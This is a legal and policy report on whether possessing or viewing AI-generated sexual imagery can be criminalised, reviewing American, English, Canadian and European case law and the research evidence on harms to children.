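# Whether possessing or viewing AI-generated sexual imagery can be made a crime

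## The images and the conduct at issue

A possession offence is the crime of knowingly having something under one's control, such as drugs, firearms or stolen goods, whether or not one shares it. Legislatures extended these laws to sexual images of children fairly late. Courts now tend to call such images child sexual abuse material (CSAM), while older statutes say "child pornography". The United States Congress began to ban them in 1977, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. By 1990, when the Supreme Court considered the issue in *Osborne v. Ohio*, nineteen American states had made it a crime merely to possess them. Some laws also contain an access offence, the crime of knowingly viewing an image or obtaining access to it, even if the viewer saves nothing.

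Legislators wrote the early laws on child sexual abuse imagery for photographs and films, which could be made only with a real child in front of the camera. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeal from Wisconsin, the Seventh Circuit observed that generative models can now produce images of invented children that are virtually indistinguishable from images of real abuse. Software can also produce sexual images of real people who never posed for them. Courts and legislatures disagree about whether a state may punish someone for possessing or viewing such images when no camera recorded any abuse.

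### Four kinds of image

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI-generated sexual imagery" as one thing. Four test cases separate what the phrase runs together.

- Case A is a wholly synthetic image of a child. It is a generated sexual image that depicts no identifiable real person, and the figure in it looks like a minor.
- Case B is an altered image of a real child. Somebody has turned the photograph or likeness of an identifiable child into a sexual image. American courts call such images "morphed".
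- Case C is a sexual deepfake of an adult: a realistic sexual image of a real, identifiable adult who did not consent to it.
- Case D is a wholly synthetic image of adults. Everyone in it looks adult and nobody in it exists.

Only B and C depict a real, identifiable person. A and B depict a child, or someone who looks like one, which matters because the law generally treats sexual depictions of children more severely than those of adults.

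American law already distinguishes images that only appear to show a minor from altered images of identifiable children. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, and in a separate provision it banned altered images of identifiable children. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry and others challenged the "appears to be" provision but not the one on altered images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" provision. It declined to rule on altered images, but remarked that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are therefore closer to photographs of abuse.

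The boundaries between the four cases are not always clear. Only apparent age separates A from D, and apparent age is a matter of judgment. The 1996 wording, for example, also covered films in which youthful-looking adults played teenagers. A generated face that happens to resemble a particular child falls somewhere between A and B. Viewers often cannot tell a case A image from a photograph of a real child, so the legal category may depend on facts that the picture does not show. In *Anderegg* the government conceded that no actual child appeared in the images or had any link to them, but in most prosecutions this will be less clear.

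### The ladder of conduct

A person's conduct with an image matters as much as its content. The law can treat making, sharing, receiving, possessing and viewing an image as separate crimes. These acts can be roughly ranked by how directly they affect other people, with viewing at the bottom.

The *Anderegg* indictment charged one man with producing images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count, leaving the other three for trial, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal in August 2026. A Canadian judge drew a similar line in *R. v. Sharpe* (1999), when the British Columbia Supreme Court struck down the ban on simple possession of CSAM but left in place the ban on possessing it in order to distribute it. (Canada's highest court later restored the first ban, with exceptions.) Possession with intent to distribute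 therefore belongs with sharing, even though the defendant may so far have done nothing except keep a file.

Receiving an image falls between making it and keeping it. Under American case law, a person may have a right to keep obscene films at home but no right to buy them, import them for private use or carry them across state lines. This is a little strange, since almost everyone who has a film at home got it from somewhere, but it follows from the principle that the state may police commerce and transport, which are public, even where it must leave possession at home alone. A generator running on the user's own computer upsets this arrangement because the image need never travel, and the person who keeps it is usually the person who made it.

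Viewing is the most limited of the acts at issue. The Ohio statute in *Osborne* made it an offence to "possess or view" the forbidden material, but the two acts differ in one practical respect. A ban on possession gives the holder a reason to destroy the material. Someone who has only viewed it has nothing to destroy, so a ban on viewing can work only by deterring people from looking.

### Why possessing and viewing are the hardest to punish

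Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person, or sends one to others, does something to that person, whereas someone who only keeps an image does not directly do anything to anyone. To justify punishing possession, the state has to connect it to a harm, either through other people, who may produce more images to meet the demand, or through what the possessor may do later. Both connections are factual claims for which a defendant can ask for evidence. They are hardest to support in Case A, because the abuse of a child, the gravest harm the state fears, played no part in making the image.

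A ban on possession also reaches into the home, as the Supreme Court considered in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Federal and state agents with a warrant to search a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film in a desk drawer. They judged the films obscene, a category of sexual material that free speech law does not otherwise protect, and Georgia convicted the man of possessing them. The Court reversed the conviction. It held that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas, and that the state's broad power over obscenity does not extend to private possession in the home.

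Georgia offered three justifications, and versions of all three return in the arguments over AI-generated images. First, it wanted to protect the viewer's mind from the effects of obscenity, which the Court took as a claim to control the moral content of a person's thoughts. Second, it argued that such films might lead to sexual crimes. The Court saw little evidence for that and said the ordinary way to prevent crime is to educate people and punish the crimes themselves. Third, it said it could not enforce its ban on distribution without a ban on possession. The Court answered that a right so basic does not give way merely to make other laws easier to enforce.

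The Court limited *Stanley* in two ways. It did not give possession as such special protection, noting that states may still punish people for having narcotics, firearms or stolen goods because possessing those rarely involves free speech. It also left room for "compelling reasons" to punish the possession of other printed or filmed material, such as papers that could injure the national defence.

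In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a case about possession of CSAM, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the private nature of the material "cuts two ways". Punishing people for what they keep in private affects freedom of thought, but grooming, the process by which an abuser wins a child's trust, also happens in private, and secrecy adds to the danger.

### What the first possession laws rested on

Twenty-one years after *Stanley*, the American Supreme Court found the compelling reasons that it had left room for. Police in Columbus, Ohio, had searched Clyde Osborne's home under a valid warrant and found four sexually explicit photographs of a nude male adolescent. An Ohio court sentenced him to six months in prison. By six votes to three, the justices held that a state may punish the possession and viewing of such photographs even in the home. (They still ordered a new trial, because the jury might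 have convicted Osborne without finding every element of the crime.)

The main reason for criminalizing possession was that buyers and collectors create demand, which producers meet by abusing children. Ohio argued that producers and sellers had gone underground, so the police could no longer solve the problem by pursuing them alone. The Court accepted that the state could act against every link in the distribution chain. Alaska had already criminalized production and distribution when its legislature's *Sponsor Statement Senate Bill 252* similarly urged lawmakers to "close the loop" by adding possession.

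The Court also reasoned that a photograph of abuse is a permanent record that may haunt the child for years, and that a ban on possession encourages people to destroy such photographs. It cited evidence that abusers show these pictures to other children to draw them into sexual activity. Ohio could say, as Georgia could not in 1969, that it was protecting particular victims and not trying to improve the defendant's mind.

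When no child was in front of a camera, the image is not a record of abuse, and the market argument no longer applies directly. In case A nobody abused a child to produce the image, so demand for more images of that kind does not by itself fund abuse. The state can still argue that synthetic images sustain demand for real ones, but that claim needs its own evidence. The argument about drawing in other children is the least affected, since it depends on what an abuser does with a picture and hardly at all on where the picture came from. Congress relied on this argument in 1996, when it found that computer-generated images posed the same risk. It is less clear whether the argument can justify a possession offence on its own, because in *Osborne* it only supplemented the concern for the children in the photographs.

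Different parts of the reasoning in *Osborne* fail to apply to the other three cases. An altered image records no abuse, but it shows a real child and can keep resurfacing in that child's life much as a photograph would. A sexual deepfake can do the same to an adult, but the special reasons for protecting children don't apply. Almost none of *Osborne* applies to case D, so a state that wanted to punish possession would have to rely on arguments similar to the ones Georgia lost with.

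### The legal tools

The American test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), which began when Marvin Miller mailed five unsolicited brochures with explicit pictures to a restaurant manager and his mother, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Miller Test*. Material is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, lustful) interest in sex; the work must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A medical textbook with pictures as explicit as Miller's would still be protected because it has serious scientific value. Since a jury must apply all three conditions to the particular work, a generated image is not obscene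 merely because it is sexual.

Strict scrutiny is the American test for a law that restricts protected speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive this test. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) cites an example from 2004, when the Court kept on hold a law that made it a crime to post material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes. The Court did so because the government had not shown that filtering software on family computers would protect children less well. A law that restricts only unprotected speech, such as the sale of obscene films, needs only a rational basis, which is the easiest standard to meet. The outcome of a case can therefore depend heavily on whether the court first classifies an image as protected speech.

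A defendant can challenge a law as applied or on its face, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, explains. In an as-applied challenge, the defendant argues that the law is unconstitutional on the facts of one case; in a facial challenge, the defendant attacks the law as a whole. Suppose a state bans every nude picture of a minor and prosecutes a doctor over a textbook. If the doctor wins an as-applied challenge, the doctor goes free but the law stays in force for others. If a facial challenge succeeds, nobody can be prosecuted under the law. In free speech cases, a facial challenge can succeed when the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. Osborne brought a facial challenge against the Ohio statute, whose text covered nudity in general, but failed because Ohio's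 supreme court had read the statute more narrowly, as a ban on lewd exhibition or a graphic focus on the genitals.

Canadian and European courts use the proportionality test. A court asks whether a limit on a right has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, and whether it goes no further than it needs to, and then weighs the limit's benefits against its harms. In the Canadian *Sharpe* litigation, two courts applied the test to the same ban and reached different results. The trial judge thought that the damage to expression and privacy outweighed the benefit. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban after adding exceptions, including a private-use exemption for some material that a person makes and keeps only for himself. According to CRIN, a children's rights organisation, the state had to show a reasoned risk of harm to children. That is a lighter burden than strict scrutiny usually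 imposes, and it leaves more to the judges' own weighing of benefits and harms.

### The question

The question in this report is whether a state may punish someone for knowingly possessing or viewing a sexual image made by software, when the image does not record real abuse and the charge does not require that the person made it, shared it or meant to share it. The answer depends on the image, because the state's reasons for punishment differ among A, B, C and D. It also depends on the country. South Korea, for instance, punishes viewing sexual deepfakes of adults, while other countries punish only making or sharing them.

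## What it means in law to possess or view a digital image

To convict someone of possessing an illegal image, prosecutors have to prove that the image falls within the statutory definition and that the accused had control over it and knew enough about it. Judges borrowed the idea of control from drug cases, but control is harder to judge for a digital image than for a physical object. A phone may keep a copy that its owner never asked for, and a deleted file may survive on the disk in a form that only a specialist can recover.

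### The definition

Some cases are decided by whether the offence covers the image, before anyone asks what the accused did. The English possession offence, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *R v Porter* (2006), covers any indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made with computer graphics or in any other way, so a realistic AI-generated image can count even if the child does not exist.

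The older of the two main American offences, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2252*, applies only if "the producing of such visual depiction involves the use of a minor", so it does not cover case A. Section 2252A is broader, but according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *Title 18, §2252A*, an accused can avoid conviction if nobody used a real minor to make the image. None of these definitions covers adults, so cases C and D need separate offences.

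### Control over copies and deleted files

Most of the law on control comes from prosecutions over photographs of real children. In *People v Kent* (2012), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the accused was a professor named James Kent. A student employee running a virus scan on his office computer found suspicious pictures, and the college eventually gave the hard drive to the police. The examiner found that Kent had downloaded and later deleted a video and more than a hundred illegal images. The browser had also kept a copy of an illegal web page in its cache, where browsers automatically store recently visited pages so that they load faster next time. There was no evidence that Kent knew about the cache.

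The trial judge convicted Kent over both the downloads and the cached page. The Court of Appeals upheld 134 convictions but reversed the two that concerned the cached page, because Kent could not knowingly possess a file he did not know existed. The lower appeal court had tried to avoid this problem by treating the cached copy as evidence that Kent had once displayed the page, and the display as a form of control. The Court of Appeals agreed that the copy was evidence of viewing, but held that viewing is not possession. To possess an image, the accused must do something more to it, such as printing, saving or downloading it.

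Courts elsewhere had reached the opposite conclusion. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, held that a person who seeks out an image and deliberately makes it appear on the screen controls it. Judge Graffeo, who agreed only with the result in *Kent*, took the same view. She argued that a viewer has power over an image because he decides how long to look and whether to save, print or close it, just as an online bank's customer has power over the page through which she moves money. But the viewer's decisions are mostly about what to do next, and someone who could save an image and does not has arguably declined to take control of it.

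American federal courts have settled on a middle position, in which a person possesses the copies a browser stores if they know it is storing them. The odd result is that two people can look at the same page for the same length of time, and only the one who knows about the copies is guilty of possession.

For deleted files, the question is whether someone who once had control has given it up. Police raided the home of Ross Porter, who worked in information technology, and recovered 3,575 still images and 40 films from his computers. He had deleted many of them and emptied the recycle bin, and he lacked the software to recover them. About 2,700 of the stills survived only as traces that could be read with equipment from the US government. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that whoever possesses a hard disk possesses every file on it.

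The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed Porter's two convictions for possession, though not his fifteen for making images. In its view, a person who has deleted an image and cannot retrieve it no longer possesses it, just as someone who destroys a paper photograph no longer possesses the photograph. Otherwise a woman who was shocked to receive an illegal picture by email and deleted it at once would still possess it for as long as the disk held a trace. The jury decides whether an image is beyond someone's control, and should consider the person's skills and software. The judges admitted that this makes possession partly subjective, and they expected juries' answers to change as more people learned to use computers.

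Deleting an image can end possession of it, but does not undo the earlier possession. Kent, like Porter, had deleted his downloads, yet his convictions for possessing them stood because the New York court asked whether he had possessed them at some point before he deleted them. English prosecutors had charged Porter with possessing the images on the day of the raid. The judges in *Porter* remarked that their problem would not have arisen if the charge had covered the earlier period.

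### From keeping to viewing

Under *Kent*, a New Yorker could deliberately look at CSAM online without committing a crime, as long as he kept nothing. English courts had closed this gap ten years earlier, without new legislation, by reading the word "make" broadly. *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002) was a Court of Appeal judgment on two appeals. Jayson had browsed illegal websites without deliberately saving anything, and his lawyer argued that a person makes an image only if he intends to store it and come back to it.

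The judges held that anyone who voluntarily calls up an image causes it to exist on the screen and so makes it, however long it stays there. The person must act deliberately, knowing that the image will be, or will probably be, an indecent image of a child. The trial judge had refused to treat the offence as simple possession, and Jayson's twelve-month sentence stood. English law thus classes viewing, the least intrusive form of conduct, as making.

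In 2008 Congress added "or knowingly accesses with intent to view" after "possesses" in section 2252A (Public Law 110-358), according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, and section 2252 now has the same phrase. The judges in *Kent* contrasted this wording with New York's. A week after their decision, the state Senate passed a bill to adopt the federal wording, as the senator Stephen Saland (2012) announced, and it is now part of New York's penal law. Under this wording, prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused saved anything or knew that the browser had done so.

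In Europe the offence came from a 2007 treaty on the protection of children. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty states that the drafters wanted to catch people who view such images online without downloading them, because some countries could not prosecute those people for procuring or possession. The accused must intend to enter a site where the images are available and know that the site contains them. States must not punish people who arrive accidentally, though repeated visits or payment can be evidence of intent. Because the offence was new, the treaty let each state opt out of it.

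The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011) requires member states to punish "knowingly obtaining access" to CSAM with a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison, the same as for possession. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced an agreement in June on an updated directive.

### What the accused must know

The accused must know that there is an image. He must also know something about what is in it, but legal systems differ on how much he must know and on who has to prove it.

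The leading American case is *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994. Rubin Gottesman's video company had sold undercover police 49 tapes of a performer who was under 18 when she made them. The federal statute punished anyone who "knowingly" transported, received or distributed such material, and grammatically "knowingly" applied only to those verbs. A lower court read it that way and struck the statute down because it did not require the accused to know the performer's age.

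The Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading "knowingly" to cover both the sexual nature of the material and the age of the performers. On the grammatical reading, which applied the word only to acts such as distributing, a chemist who returned a roll of developed film without looking at it would be a criminal if it turned out to contain such pictures. The Court included age because sexually explicit films of adults are generally lawful, so whether a sale is a crime depends on the performer's age. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the statute plainly did not say this, and that dealers in hard-core pornography could fairly bear the risk of getting an age wrong. The majority left that risk with producers, who can ask the performers how old they are. The possession provision has the same structure, so the same reading fits it.

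A generated figure has no date of birth, so in case A the accused can know only that the figure looks like a child. A law that covers such images therefore has to use apparent age as the test.

The reasoning in *X-Citement Video* suggests that, under section 2252, prosecutors should have to prove that the accused knew a real child was involved, because since *Ashcroft* that fact too can separate a crime from protected speech. As generators improve, it becomes easier to believe a defendant who says he thought a photograph was generated. Jurors can still infer knowledge from circumstances of the kind Judge Graffeo listed in *Kent*, such as how many images someone viewed and how often. A defendant who makes the opposite mistake and takes a synthetic image for a photograph is guilty of an attempt at most, because nobody used a minor to produce it. In England neither mistake helps the defendant,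 since the offence covers both photographs and pseudo-photographs.

English law also divides the burden of proof differently. In the Court of Appeal's *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), a man said that contacts had sent him unsolicited illegal videos over WhatsApp. The court held that prosecutors must prove that he could open the files and knew he had received an image or a group of images. They do not have to prove that he knew what the images showed. If he did not know, he must show that this is more likely than not. The LCCSA's *R v Edward John C* (2004), a case note from an association of London defence solicitors, adds that a defendant succeeds if he had never looked at the picture and had no reason to think that it showed a child indecently. South Korean legislators argued over whether to include the word "knowingly" in their offence of viewing sexual deepfakes.

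### Defences

English law gives a person charged with possession two other defences. One is a legitimate reason for having the image. The other is that the accused was sent the image without any request and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Okoro relied on the second, but the police had found one of the videos in a password-protected folder on his phone nine months after it arrived, and the jury convicted him.

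None of these defences applies to a charge of making. Smith, the other appellant in the 2002 case, had opened an email attachment, and his lawyer argued that Parliament could not have meant "make" to cover this when it had provided no defence. The judges rejected the argument, but accepted that someone who opens an attachment without any idea of what is in it commits no offence, because he lacks the necessary knowledge. In Smith's case, the sender's message thanked him for a picture he had posted to a newsgroup, and the judges held that a jury could find he must have known what was likely to be attached.

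The American federal defence is narrower. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it covers only people who had fewer than three images and who promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to the police. European Union law punishes only conduct "without right", a phrase that lets member states exempt medical and scientific work, police investigations and the hotlines that take reports of CSAM.

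### One image in a group chat

Suppose someone posts a wholly synthetic sexual image of a child in a group chat, and a man in the chat taps on it, looks for a few seconds and closes the app without saving anything. Suppose also that the law where he lives treats synthetic images like photographs, since otherwise the image would fall outside the legal definition and it wouldn't matter whether he had possessed or viewed it.

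Under a pure possession offence, as the judges interpreted it in *Kent*, a man who is sent an unsolicited image is not guilty merely because he looked at it. The app may have stored the picture on his phone automatically, as WhatsApp did with Okoro's videos, but he is still not guilty if he doesn't know that. If he does know and can open the picture whenever he likes, he possesses it, at least in England, even if he never chose to save it. He then needs the defence for unsolicited images, which will probably succeed if he deletes the picture within a few days and probably fail if he leaves it there for months.

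Under an access offence, his guilt depends on what he knew when he opened the image, regardless of what the app stored. If nothing had warned him, he is not guilty. If the earlier messages made clear what the image was and he opened it in order to look, he committed the offence at that moment. Deleting the picture a minute later does not undo the offence unless the statute extends its defence of prompt deletion to access. If he opens the image again the next day, he can no longer say that he did not know what it was.

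The European wording requires that a person intend to enter a site and know what is there. It would clearly apply to him if the group existed to share such images, but less clearly if one member had posted one picture among thousands of ordinary messages. In England the result is much the same as under an access offence, except that the charge would be making such an image.

### The objection that possession offences punish risk

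The criminal law scholars Markus Dubber and Andrew Ashworth have criticised possession offences in general. Dubber's *Policing Possession* (2001) argued that possession is a relation between a person and a thing and hardly an act at all. In his view, it appeals to the state because it is easy to detect and prove, so the police can use it to remove people they regard as dangerous without waiting for them to hurt anyone. Ashworth's *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) argued that it is generally wrong to convict people for what they or others might later do with a thing unless they intend the harmful use, because they can still decide against it.

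One reply to Dubber is that modern possession offences do require a kind of conduct. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, possession is an act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing or knew of his control over it for long enough to get rid of it. The English defence for unsolicited images has a similar effect. The law punishes the decision to keep the image. An access offence answers Dubber better, since opening a file is plainly an act, but it does not answer Ashworth's objection.

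The best reply to Ashworth is that possessing or viewing such an image can be a wrong in itself, whatever happens later. Judge Graffeo argued in *Kent* that a child is violated each time someone views the record of the abuse, because the child never consented to its circulation. She also argued that viewers add to demand even when they pay nothing, since free pictures exist to draw people to paid sites. Judge Smith, who joined the majority, was not persuaded that this justified punishing every viewer. On her reading, someone who clicked on a single free picture could face up to seven years in prison, which he thought severe for a person "many would think more pathetic than evil". He doubted that harsh punishment of the most marginal users would end the trade any more than it had ended the drug trade.

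Judge Graffeo's first argument can be extended to case B, and perhaps to case C, because those images also show a real person who did not agree to them. It does not apply to case A, where there is nobody to violate, so a possession offence there rests on risk alone. That risk is also less direct than with a weapon. A gun's owner might fire it, but an image can only be looked at. (Possessing the software that generates such images, which British and European Union legislators have also addressed, is linked to harm even less directly.) Ashworth's objection therefore applies fully to case A unless the state can produce evidence that the risk is real.

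## The argument from harm and the evidence for it

Supporters of possession offences for synthetic images point to five kinds of harm to children. Such images might sustain a market for real abuse, help abusers groom children, lead viewers to abuse children themselves, or overwhelm investigators with pictures of children who do not exist. They may also come from models trained on images of real abuse. Each claim depends on a chain of causes, and justifying a possession offence requires every link to hold, including the one between keeping an image and harm to a child. Most research on viewers concerns people the police caught with photographs of real children, so applying it to case A requires a further inference.

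### A market for real abuse

The market claim was the Supreme Court's main reason in *Osborne* for allowing a ban on possession. It is close to common sense for photographs, but nobody had tested it well even for them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult, reviewed the literature in 2012. Its *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) reports that researchers had not yet examined whether punishment had affected the commercial or non-commercial market since the arrival of the internet and file-sharing software. The typical offender in the Commission's 2010 data shared files without making money. Someone who downloads a free picture from a stranger's computer pays nobody, and the abuser who made the picture may never know about the download.

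The best evidence for the claim is the Commission's observation that some members of online communities had produced new images to gain access to other people's. Demand of that kind causes abuse even though no money changes hands. Among people sentenced for possession in fiscal year 2019, 36.4% had taken part in such a community, though the Commission's definition was so broad that receiving one image by email could satisfy it. Of the same group, 56.2% had also distributed images. Many of the people who contribute to this exchange therefore also share images, and laws against sharing already cover them.

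In case A, the argument needs another step. Collectors might trade synthetic images for real ones, or might tire of them and go looking for photographs. Both are plausible but remain conjectures. The argument is stronger where software reworks existing photographs of abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, offenders use AI to turn existing child sexual abuse material of known victims into new material, which gives the original photographs a continuing use.

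### Grooming

In *Osborne*, the Court also relied on evidence that abusers use such pictures to lure children into sexual activity. This supports a possession offence only if keeping the pictures from abusers would spare some children from abuse.

Of the 1,340 offenders sampled in the Commission's 2021 study, 93 (6.9%) had sent pornography to minors. That count includes adult pornography, the offenders' pictures of themselves, and approaches to undercover officers posing as minors, so fewer must have sent CSAM to a real child, at least among the cases that reached the files. Many cases never do, because children often don't report abuse.

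NCMEC says some offenders use generated material to build fake social media accounts and approach children, while others blackmail a child with an altered image, sometimes after the child has refused to send a real one. In blackmail, the image harms the child directly, without having to persuade the child of anything. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), reports of online enticement, a category that includes sexual blackmail, reached 1.4 million in 2025, 156% more than in 2024. NCMEC does not separately count the cases that involved a generated image.

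One objection is that an abuser without CSAM can use adult pornography, which is lawful for him to own and easy to find. Supporters can answer that only a picture of an apparent child can make a child think that other children do this. The other objection is that showing the picture to a child, or threatening a child with it, is already a serious crime. In *Anderegg*, the court dismissed the possession charge but not the charge of sending generated images to a minor. A possession offence adds the chance to act before the abuser approaches anyone, which is the kind of reason Ashworth distrusted.

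### From viewing to contact offences

The claim that viewing leads to contact offences, meaning sexual offences that involve physical contact with a victim, has attracted the most research. For its 2012 report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission studied 1,654 people sentenced in federal court in fiscal year 2010 for possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM. Its staff searched the presentence reports, which probation officers write for judges, for other illegal sexual behaviour before or alongside the offence. According to *USSC Update*, its slides on the findings, 520 people (31.4%) had a previous conviction or a finding of such behaviour in the presentence report. Including allegations raised the number to 581 (35.1%).

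The Commission's 2021 study repeated this analysis for 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019, and called the behaviour "aggravating conduct". The share was 48.0% overall. Among the 569 people sentenced for possession, it was 43.9%, up from 29.8% in the 2010 data.

Aggravating conduct covers much more than abusing children, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of possessors abuse children. It includes soliciting a minor online, even when the "minor" was a police officer, and earlier convictions for possessing CSAM. It also includes admissions and allegations that never led to a conviction. Contact offences against minors appeared in the files of 392 people, or 29.3% of the whole sample, which includes distributors. Courts had convicted 149 of them (11.1% of the sample) of such an offence.

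Psychologists have pooled the results of earlier studies in meta-analyses. The first large one, Seto, Hanson and Babchishin's *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (2011), found that about one online offender in eight had a contact offence in official records, while about one in two admitted to one in self-reports. The most recent, *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation* by Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues (2025), pooled 30 samples totalling 25,978 people.

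| Study | Other offending before or alongside the image offence | New sexual offences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2012 report | 35.1% of 1,654 people, including non-contact offences and allegations | 7% of 660 people, over 8½ years on average |
| U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2021 report | 48.0% of 1,340 people, on a similar definition | 4.3% of 1,093 people within three years; 1.3% for a contact offence |
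| Seto, Hanson and Babchishin | Contact offences only: 12% of 4,464 in official records, 55% of 523 by their own account | 4.6% of 2,630 people over 1½ to 6 years; 2.0% for a contact offence |
| Baskurt and colleagues | Not the subject of the study | 5.9% over five years on average; 1.5% for a contact offence (official records) |

### Why a share of convicted offenders is not an effect

The figures on earlier offending cover only people the police caught. Abusers are easier to catch than people who only look at images, because their victims may come forward, so the figures can overstate the share of all viewers who have committed abuse.

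Suppose 10,000 men view CSAM and 200 of them (2%) have abused a child. The police catch half of the abusers, often because a victim speaks up and officers then search the man's computer. They catch only 1% of the other 9,800. If everyone caught is convicted, about half of the 198 convicted men (100) have abused a child, compared with 2% of all the viewers.

The example does not show whether looking causes abuse. To find out, we need a second group of 10,000 men who are similar in every other way but never look at such images. If 200 of them have also abused a child, looking makes no difference. If only 100 have, looking doubles the risk, and if 400 have, looking halves it. The share among the convicted viewers is about half in all three cases, because the calculation leaves out the men who don't look.

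It is hard to find men who view CSAM and men who don't who are otherwise similar, because sexual interest in children makes a man more likely both to look at CSAM and to abuse a child. Viewing and abuse would therefore be correlated even if neither caused the other. The Commission also counted conduct "prior to, or concurrent with" the image offence, and abuse that a man committed before he first saw such an image cannot have resulted from it.

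Studies that follow offenders over time can at least establish the order of events. Baskurt and colleagues compared people whose only recorded sexual offences involved images with people who also had a contact offence. By the end of the follow-up, 0.6% of the image-only group had a new contact offence on record, against 8.8% of the mixed group. This is evidence against the idea that viewing is a common first step towards abuse, but it does not prove that viewing has no effect. Official records miss most abuse, the men were often under supervision after release, and the studies' design did not require a comparison group of similar men who had never viewed such images.

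In 2012 the Commission read the research as showing that viewing was correlated with other sexual offending, but that most studies suggested viewing alone did not cause further offences in people without other risk factors, mainly antisocial tendencies and deviant sexual beliefs. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that images make a small group of already dangerous people more dangerous, better than it fits the general claim, but a possession offence applies to everyone.

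These studies all cover people convicted over real CSAM, and almost all the cases predate realistic generators. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it taken down, nevertheless asserts in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that AI-generated CSAM increases the risk of contact offending. The report draws on the views of the charity's analysts and on excerpts from offenders' forums, which can show what some users say they want but not what they go on to do.

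### The opposite claim: substitution

If images can encourage abuse, they might also replace it. On this view, some people who would otherwise seek out real CSAM, or a real child, use synthetic images instead, so banning those images would do harm.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond, an emeritus professor at the University of Hawaii, and the Czech researchers Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss, published online in 2010 and in print in 2011. The communist government had banned all pornography. After 1989 the ban ended and pornography quickly became easy to get, and possessing CSAM was not yet a crime. Reported child sexual abuse then fell significantly. Reported rapes stayed about the same, and lesser sexual offences such as indecent exposure fell, while murder and other non-sexual violence rose. The researchers compared this with similar results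 from Denmark and Japan.

The rise in other crime supports the study's finding, because it makes it less likely that the police were recording fewer crimes of every kind. But the study is a before-and-after comparison, and much else in the country changed at the same time, including the police, the courts and perhaps people's willingness to report a relative. Reports are also a poor measure of abuse. In the United States, platforms sent the CyberTipline 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the rise to a law that widened the duty to report.

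The Czech study has a more basic weakness as evidence about CSAM: the change after 1989 was mainly in the supply of adult pornography. The law tolerated possession of CSAM, but that does not show how many people had any, or whether those people were the ones who stopped abusing children. The study is even weaker evidence about synthetic images. Schirrmacher, among others, soon criticized its thesis in *Producing artificial Child Pornography in order to reduce Child Molestation*.

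The Commission's 2012 review also reported evidence against substitution, including research in which viewing CSAM did not reduce the likelihood of other offences against children, and in which offenders who called their viewing preventative were less likely to take responsibility for what they had done. But this evidence has the same flaw as the evidence on the other side. If images did keep some men from offending, those men would seldom appear in a sample of convicted offenders.

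Producers might also substitute AI-generated imagery for real abuse, using software to avoid the risk of abusing a child, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Ashcroft*. There is little sign of this so far. In 2025 the IWF assessed 63,682 criminal videos, of which 3,443, or about 5%, were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. However, the IWF counts what its analysts find online, which may differ from what people produce. A proper test of substitution would give some people access to synthetic images and withhold it from similar people, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve that.

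### Hiding real victims

When investigators find a new picture of abuse, they try to identify the child. If the child does not exist, the effort is wasted, and a real child may wait longer for help. Investigators may also mistake a photograph of a real victim for a generated image and move on.

AI-generated images are hard to tell from real ones, and getting harder, according to IWF findings reported by Desmarais (2026). The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim whose likeness it uses. That method doesn't work when the face is unfamiliar. Much of the sorting falls on NCMEC, whose staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent in reports had marked just over 11,000.

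It is much less clear that synthetic images are overwhelming anyone yet, and the headline figures have been badly misleading. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In March 2026 it put the 2025 total at more than 1.5 million, but Amazon's AI division had sent 1.1 million of those without any actionable information. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained part of the problem in January 2026, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for several different things. Amazon ticked it when an automatic scan of its training data seemed to match known CSAM, and none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image.

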